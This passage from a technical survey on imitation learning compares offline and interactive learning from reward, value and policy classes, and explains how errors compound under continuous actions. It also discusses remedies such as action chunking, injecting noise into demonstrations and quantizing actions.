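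Knowing the reward helps less than knowing the expert's value function. In another family of two-step problems, the learner knows the true reward and can query the expert, but still needs on the order of X/ε episodes. The reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. The learner must find the right action separately for each starting state, by asking the expert or by trying an action and seeing where it leads. A value function would contain this information, but a value function class covering all these problems would need a log-size of order X, so this result is consistent with OVI's guarantee.

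Together, these results determine which assumptions allow a learner to succeed with a number of demonstrations or queries that is polynomial in the horizon, the accuracy and the log-size of its class:

- If the class contains only the true reward function, neither offline nor interactive learning is always possible.
- If the class contains the expert's value function, interactive learning is possible (with an extra factor of log A), but offline learning is not.
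- If the class contains the expert's policy, both are possible, by cloning or DAgger.

These results describe the worst case when the learner has no other information about the environment. The adversarial methods in the previous section do not contradict them, because those methods also assume a class that contains the transitions or satisfies Bellman completeness.

### Where offline learning from values does work

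Offline learning from rewards is possible when there is only one step. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case for learning to answer questions from correct demonstrations. A question may have many correct answers, and the expert gives one of them. The learner has a class of reward functions, each specifying which answers are correct. Viano and colleagues list the number of demonstrations needed as the logarithm of the class's size, divided by ε², with a faster rate if the expert is optimal.

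Suppose there are 1,000 questions with two correct answers each. A single reward function describes all the correct answers, but an expert could choose among them in 2^1000 ways. The learner can safely give a different correct answer from the expert if the task has only one step, but in a two-step task an equally good first action may lead to a state where the learner cannot determine the right action, as in the example with g and b.

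The method can also treat a whole text as one action, because the transitions in text generation are known. But it must then search over complete responses for the one with the highest estimated reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. OVI chooses one token at a time, which replaces this search with 100 much smaller ones, but it needs expert queries and a class that can represent the value of partial answers. Estimating these values resembles using process reward models, which score the steps of an answer, but Viano and colleagues have not tested OVI on language models.

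Moulin, Neu and Viano introduced an offline method for longer tasks, SPOIL, in 2025. It uses the performance difference lemma in its other form,

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_h E[ Q_h^π(s_h, a_h) − V_h^π(s_h) ],

where the states and actions now come from the expert. The demonstrations contain exactly these states, so the learner needs no queries. But the formula involves the learner's own value function, which changes with its policy. SPOIL therefore requires a class that contains the value function of every policy it might produce.

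As with Bellman completeness, enlarging the class may not satisfy this condition, because the new functions lead to new policies whose values the class must also contain. In the two-step example, a learner that does not know what to do in b has a lower value there than in g. Its value function must therefore record which first action leads to b in each of the 1,000 starting states. A class that covers every combination of these actions has a log-size of at least 693 instead of 1.4.

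SPOIL's bound on the number of demonstrations has the same order as OVI's bound on the number of expert answers. Viano and colleagues show that SPOIL can also work when the class is only assumed to contain the expert's value function, if the expert is optimal and visits all relevant states often enough, though they do not consider this requirement easy to satisfy. A variant of OVI that queries the expert on a mixture of the expert's and the learner's episodes works if either OVI's or SPOIL's condition on the class holds, and it does not require knowing which one holds.

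### Small learners and larger experts

Viano and colleagues used four simulated control tasks from the Gymnasium library, including CartPole and Acrobot, to test whether values are easier to represent in practice. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners were networks of the same depth, with widths from 2 to 64. Cloning and SPOIL received 10 demonstrations, while DAgger and OVI queried the expert along the learner's own episodes for 10 rounds. The results are averages over 50 random seeds.

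Cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks at a network width of 64, but both got worse as the network shrank. OVI performed best across the range of widths and still did well at a width of 2. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially on CartPole and Acrobot. The theory predicts this pattern if small networks can represent the expert's values better than its actions.

But network width is only a proxy for what a class contains. The comparison does not show that a network of width 2 can represent the expert's value function, or that cloning failed because no network of that size could represent the expert's policy. Cloning may also have failed because small networks can be harder to train.

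A second experiment used an enlarged version of the small problem from the offline lower bound. OVI's gap shrank much faster than DAgger's. DAgger's distribution over episodes moved closer to the expert's, while OVI's stayed equally far away. OVI thus matched the expert's return without matching its behaviour, which is a drawback if the behaviour itself matters. OVI's guarantee also covers only rewards for which 𝒬 contains the expert's value function, whereas a policy that matches the expert's distribution over episodes does well under every reward.

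The Gymnasium experiments also did not use the algorithm from the theorem, exact OVI, which learns a separate policy for each step and so needs memory and computation that grow with the horizon. They used a stationary approximation, with one policy for all steps. The proof requires the policies for earlier steps to be finished before expert answers are collected for the next step, which is impossible when all steps share a policy. The theorem therefore does not explain why the approximation succeeded, and the experiments do not test the bound's dependence on H and ε. Q-OVI can produce a stationary policy with a guarantee, but whether a computationally efficient method can do so is an open question.

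## Continuous actions and unstable errors

The horizon-free bound for cloning a deterministic expert depends on the probability ρ that the learner and the expert choose different actions at some point in an episode. If the action is a steering angle and the expert turns the wheel by 12.3 degrees, a learner that turns it by 12.3001 degrees has chosen a different action. Differences this small occur at almost every step, so ρ is close to 1. The bound Rρ on the imitation gap is then barely better than R, which holds for any learner.

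Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider an expert whose action is an unknown function of a state between 0 and 1, and never changes faster than the state does. From N random examples, a learner can estimate this function with an average error of order 1/N, but if only exact matches count, its error rate is still 1 however large N is. The theorem by Foster and colleagues remains true, but log|Π| is infinite for this class, because no finite set of deterministic policies comes close to all the others in Hellinger distance.

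The learner will therefore make small errors, and the imitation gap depends on whether they shrink or grow as the episode continues.

### How errors can grow in a stable environment

Suppose the state is a single number that follows

s_{t+1} = 0.9·s_t + a_t.

In this example, the next state is 0.9s + a, where s is the current state and a is the action. Without any action, a deviation from zero shrinks by 10% per step. The expert starts at zero and stays there by always choosing a = 0. A learner with the rule a = 0.2s matches every demonstration, because it also chooses 0 when s = 0. But away from zero, its rule makes the next state 1.1s, so a deviation grows by 10% per step. Over 100 steps, an initial error of 0.0001 is multiplied by 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and grows to 1.38.

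Greater accuracy helps little, because an initial error ten times smaller reaches the same size only 24 steps later. At 100 steps, the growth factor 1.1^100 is close to the H² = 10,000 of the tabular analysis, but at 200 steps, 1.1^200 is about 190 million, while H² is 40,000. The imitation gap, however, stops growing once the learner has lost all the reward it can.

This environment is stable even in the strong sense that Simchowitz and colleagues use, exponential incremental stability. Compare two runs with different starting states and different actions. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and λ < 1 for which

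‖s_{t+1} − s'_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cλ^t ‖s_1 − s'_1‖ + Σ Cλ^(t−k) ‖a_k − a'_k‖, summed over k = 1, …, t.

In the example, C = 1 and λ = 0.9. Action errors of 0.01 at every step shift the state by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the episode is. This bound doesn't limit the deviation of the learner above, because its action errors grow with the state's deviation.

An environment is open-loop stable if the condition holds when the actions are chosen in advance. It is closed-loop stable if the condition holds when the expert reacts to the state and the a_k are disturbances added to the expert's actions.

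### Two environments with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a pair of environments in which no smooth rule that copies the expert is safe, so avoiding rules like a = 0.2·s does not always protect the learner. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action adds a_x to x and a_y to y. For one value of the construction's parameter, the next state (x', y') and the expert's actions are as follows, with rounded numbers.

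| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| x' | 1.27x + 0.4y + a_x | −0.93x + 0.4y + a_x |
| y' | −0.4x + 0.47y + a_y | 0.47y + a_y |
| Expert's a_x | −1.27x − 0.4y | 0.93x − 0.4y |
| Expert's a_y | 0.4x | 0 |

Both environments are stable, whether or not the expert controls them. The demonstrations start at x = 0 and stay there, so in both environments they show only the actions a_x = −0.4y and a_y = 0.

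A learner that copies this behaviour near zero uses a_x = kx − 0.4y, where the data do not determine k. The next x is (1.27 + k)x in the first environment and (−0.93 + k)x in the second. Errors shrink in the first only if k is between −2.27 and −0.27, and in the second only if k is between −0.07 and 1.93. These ranges do not overlap, and the best compromise, k = −0.17, multiplies the size of the error by 1.1 per step in both.

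Taking no action would be safe in both environments. In the first, it is safe because y pushes x back towards zero. The expert's −0.4y cancels this push, so a learner that copies the expert loses the stabilising effect.

In the rest of the construction, half of the episodes start in a different region, where the expert's action is a complicated smooth function that the learner can only estimate. This initial estimation error moves x away from zero at the next step, and no demonstration shows what the expert would do there.

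In the two-coordinate example, a single expert answer at a state with x ≠ 0 would reveal which environment the learner is in. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves a related benefit for controlling a plasma, where cloning errors can grow exponentially with time. If the learner imitates the expert accurately on the states it visits, as DAgger aims to do, errors grow at most polynomially.

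### The lower bounds

The main theorem covers what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple learners, which choose each action from the current state alone. A simple learner's average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. Let L bound the slope of the average action and M the rate at which that slope changes.

The theorem gives a family of stable environments with smooth, deterministic experts. Some simple learner achieves a training error of order ε_N on all of them, measured as the distance between its actions and the expert's on the expert's own states. Yet for every simple learner there is a problem in the family on which its imitation gap is at least of order

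min( 1.05^H · ε_N, 1/(ML²) ).

The second term covers learners that deliberately deviate from the expert to stay stable. For one choice of the family, ε_N is 1/√N. Adding 100 steps to the task then multiplies the first term by 131, and offsetting that increase takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

The bound holds however the learner uses the demonstrations. It applies to offline reinforcement learning and to adversarial methods that run no episodes in the environment, even when these methods are given the cost function. A learner given the dynamics could avoid the bound by considering only policies that keep the environment stable.

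If the environment may be unstable without the expert's control, the bound rises to order min(2^H · ε_N, 1) and applies to every learner that has only ordinary demonstrations, including learners with memory. The theorem requires H ≤ ½e^(d/8), where d is the dimension of the state, so a horizon of 100 requires at least 43 dimensions.

### Learners that escape

Each restriction on simple learners matters. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem,

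s_{t+1} = ±1.1·s_t + a_t,

using a general factor where 1.1 appears here. The learner doesn't know the sign. Any fixed rule a = ks multiplies errors by at least 1.1 for one of the two signs, but other kinds of policy do better:

- **Alternating.** The learner plays −1.1s at odd steps and 1.1s at even ones. One of the first two actions cancels the error exactly, after it has grown by a factor of at most 2.2.
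- **Using memory.** The learner works out the sign from the first transition and cancels the error from then on.
- **Randomising.** The learner picks −1.1s or 1.1s with equal probability. After ten steps the error is zero in all but one of 1,024 cases, but in that case it is about 2,700 times as large as at the start.

In simulations of the hard stable environment, ordinary cloning's errors grew rapidly, and they got worse during training even as the validation loss fell. Random actions outperformed every learned policy. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved them further.

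### Action chunking

Action chunking, which is standard in robotics, means executing several actions before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that it can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

In the first example, suppose the learner with the rule a = 0.2·s wrongly believes that the environment follows s_{t+1} = 0.5·s_t + a_t. It expects deviations to shrink by a factor of 0.7 per step, so it plans the actions 0.2s, 0.14s, 0.098s and so on. If it executes ℓ of these without observing the state, the true deviation at the end is 2·0.9^ℓ − 0.7^ℓ times the initial one. This factor is 1.1 for ℓ = 1, as before, but 0.67 for ℓ = 10. After ten chunks of ten actions, less than 2% of the initial error remains, whereas a learner that observes the state at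 every step has multiplied the error by 13,800 over the same 100 steps. Chunks of six actions are long enough for errors to shrink.

The theorem requires a deterministic, open-loop stable environment and policies whose actions change at a bounded rate with the state. The learner must also choose a policy that is stable in its model of the environment, though the model need not be accurate. If the chunks are long enough, the squared error in the learner's own episodes is at most a constant times its squared error on the expert's states. Both errors are sums over the episode, and the constant does not depend on H. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants describing the policy and the environment, but it can still be large if disturbances fade slowly.

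Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated robotic manipulation task, with a deterministic expert and full state information. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. Training the model to predict long sequences but executing only the first action had much less effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that is not open-loop stable, chunking made performance much worse.

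Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, question the usual explanation that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions. They compare chunking with a delayed policy, which decides at every step but uses the state from k steps earlier, when errors have had less time to accumulate. In the scalar example, a delay of two steps is just enough for stability, since 0.9 + 0.2·0.7² = 0.998 is below 1.

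Their theory assumes smooth deterministic dynamics in which errors need not fade. A policy that uses the current state can turn a training error of ε into a loss of order 2^H·ε. For chunked and delayed policies that predict the expert well k steps ahead, the loss bound is (k + 1)^(H/k)·ε. At H = 100, the factor multiplying ε falls from about 10³⁰ to 26 billion for k = 10 and 4.1 million for k = 20. This bound still grows exponentially in H for any fixed k, unlike the bound by Zhang and colleagues, which relies on stability.

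The table gives success rates in per cent on simulated manipulation tasks, with the best chunk length or delay. In the last column, a chunking model uses a new random delay at every step.

| Benchmark | Current state | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
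| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the advantage of random delays over fixed ones to an averaging effect like that of a model ensemble. In three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations each, random delays did at least as well as chunking. But at control rates of 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies did worse than chunking.

These success rates reflect more than error growth. The human demonstrators often paused for several steps, for example before pulling a drawer open. A policy that receives only the current state has no record of how long it has waited, so it would reproduce these pauses badly even if errors never grew. The Tool Hang experiment by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem because its expert reacted only to the current state.

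### Noise during the demonstrations

Chunking cannot help in general if the environment is unstable without control, because errors grow while the learner isn't looking. The lower bound for unstable environments rules out every method that uses only ordinary demonstrations, so Zhang and colleagues change how the demonstrations are collected:

1. The expert records half of the demonstrations as usual.
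2. In the other half, random noise of size σ disturbs each action as the expert executes it.
3. The recordings always contain the action the expert intended, without the noise.
4. The learner clones the combined data.

In the pair of environments above, noise would move x away from zero, and the learner could tell from the expert's correction whether the expert uses −1.27x or 0.93x. More generally, the learner's mistakes affect the state only through its actions, so noise in the actions pushes the state most strongly in the directions where mistakes do the most damage. The noise therefore doesn't need to explore every direction.

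If the expert keeps the environment stable and the dynamics and policies are smooth, the theorem shows that the squared error in the learner's episodes is at most of order H/σ² times its squared training error on the combined data. The noise size σ can be fixed, if it is small enough for the smoothness of the problem. If every demonstration were noisy, an error of order σ⁴ could remain, because the noise shifts the expert away from its normal path.

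On HalfCheetah, cloning with large enough noise performed about as well as DAgger, although the expert never saw the learner's episodes. The expert's intended actions had to be recorded, because training on the noisy actions failed badly at σ = 1, where the noise changed each component of the action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Noise this large may be unsuitable for delicate work on a real robot.

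### Rounding the actions

Another remedy is to divide the action space into bins, so that exact matches become possible and log loss works again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that, for a stochastic expert, the gap is then at most of order

H√(log(|Π|/δ)/N) + H²ε_q,

where ε_q is the rounding error. More demonstrations do not reduce the second term. Ignoring constants, keeping it below 1 at a horizon of 100 takes a rounding error of 0.0001.

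The bound requires exponential stability and policies that give nearly the same action probabilities in nearby states. If a policy's actions follow a normal distribution with mean s and standard deviation 0.1, moving from s = 0.500 to 0.501 changes the probability of any set of actions by at most 0.4 percentage points. Under the deterministic rule a = s, the action distributions at those two states don't overlap. Deterministic experts therefore need a weaker condition, which regular bins can satisfy but learned groupings of actions may not. The paper constructs a stable problem where a learned grouping has a tiny average rounding error on the expert's states, yet the gap is of order H even with unlimited data.

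### Why Walker2d can still be easy

Foster and colleagues found in experiments that cloning lost about the same share of the return on Walker2d at 50 steps as at 500. This is consistent with the lower bounds, because they apply to specially constructed problems. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned policy itself keeps the environment stable, the gap is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − λ) times the training error, with no factor of H.

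The constant gap suggests that the cloned walkers were mostly stable in this sense. If errors had grown by a factor of 1.1 per step, a deviation of 0.0001 would have reached 1 after 97 steps, and most of the longer episodes would have gone wrong.

The variety in the demonstrations may explain part of this. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert keeps the environment stable and the states it visits are spread out smoothly enough in every direction. The hard construction lacks this spread because x stays at zero after the first step. Walker2d demonstrations probably vary more around the normal stride, but it is unclear whether they satisfy the theorem's condition.

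The horizon-free theorem alone cannot explain the Walker2d result. The expert always took its mean action, while the learner sampled its actions from a normal distribution, so the probability that their actions matched exactly was zero.

Walker2d can also be hard. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) cloned deterministic experts on several MuJoCo tasks and focused on Walker partly because the rewards of cloned policies fluctuated much more during training there than on Ant or Humanoid. Whether a cloned walker remains stable may therefore depend on when training stops, as well as on the task and the number of demonstrations.
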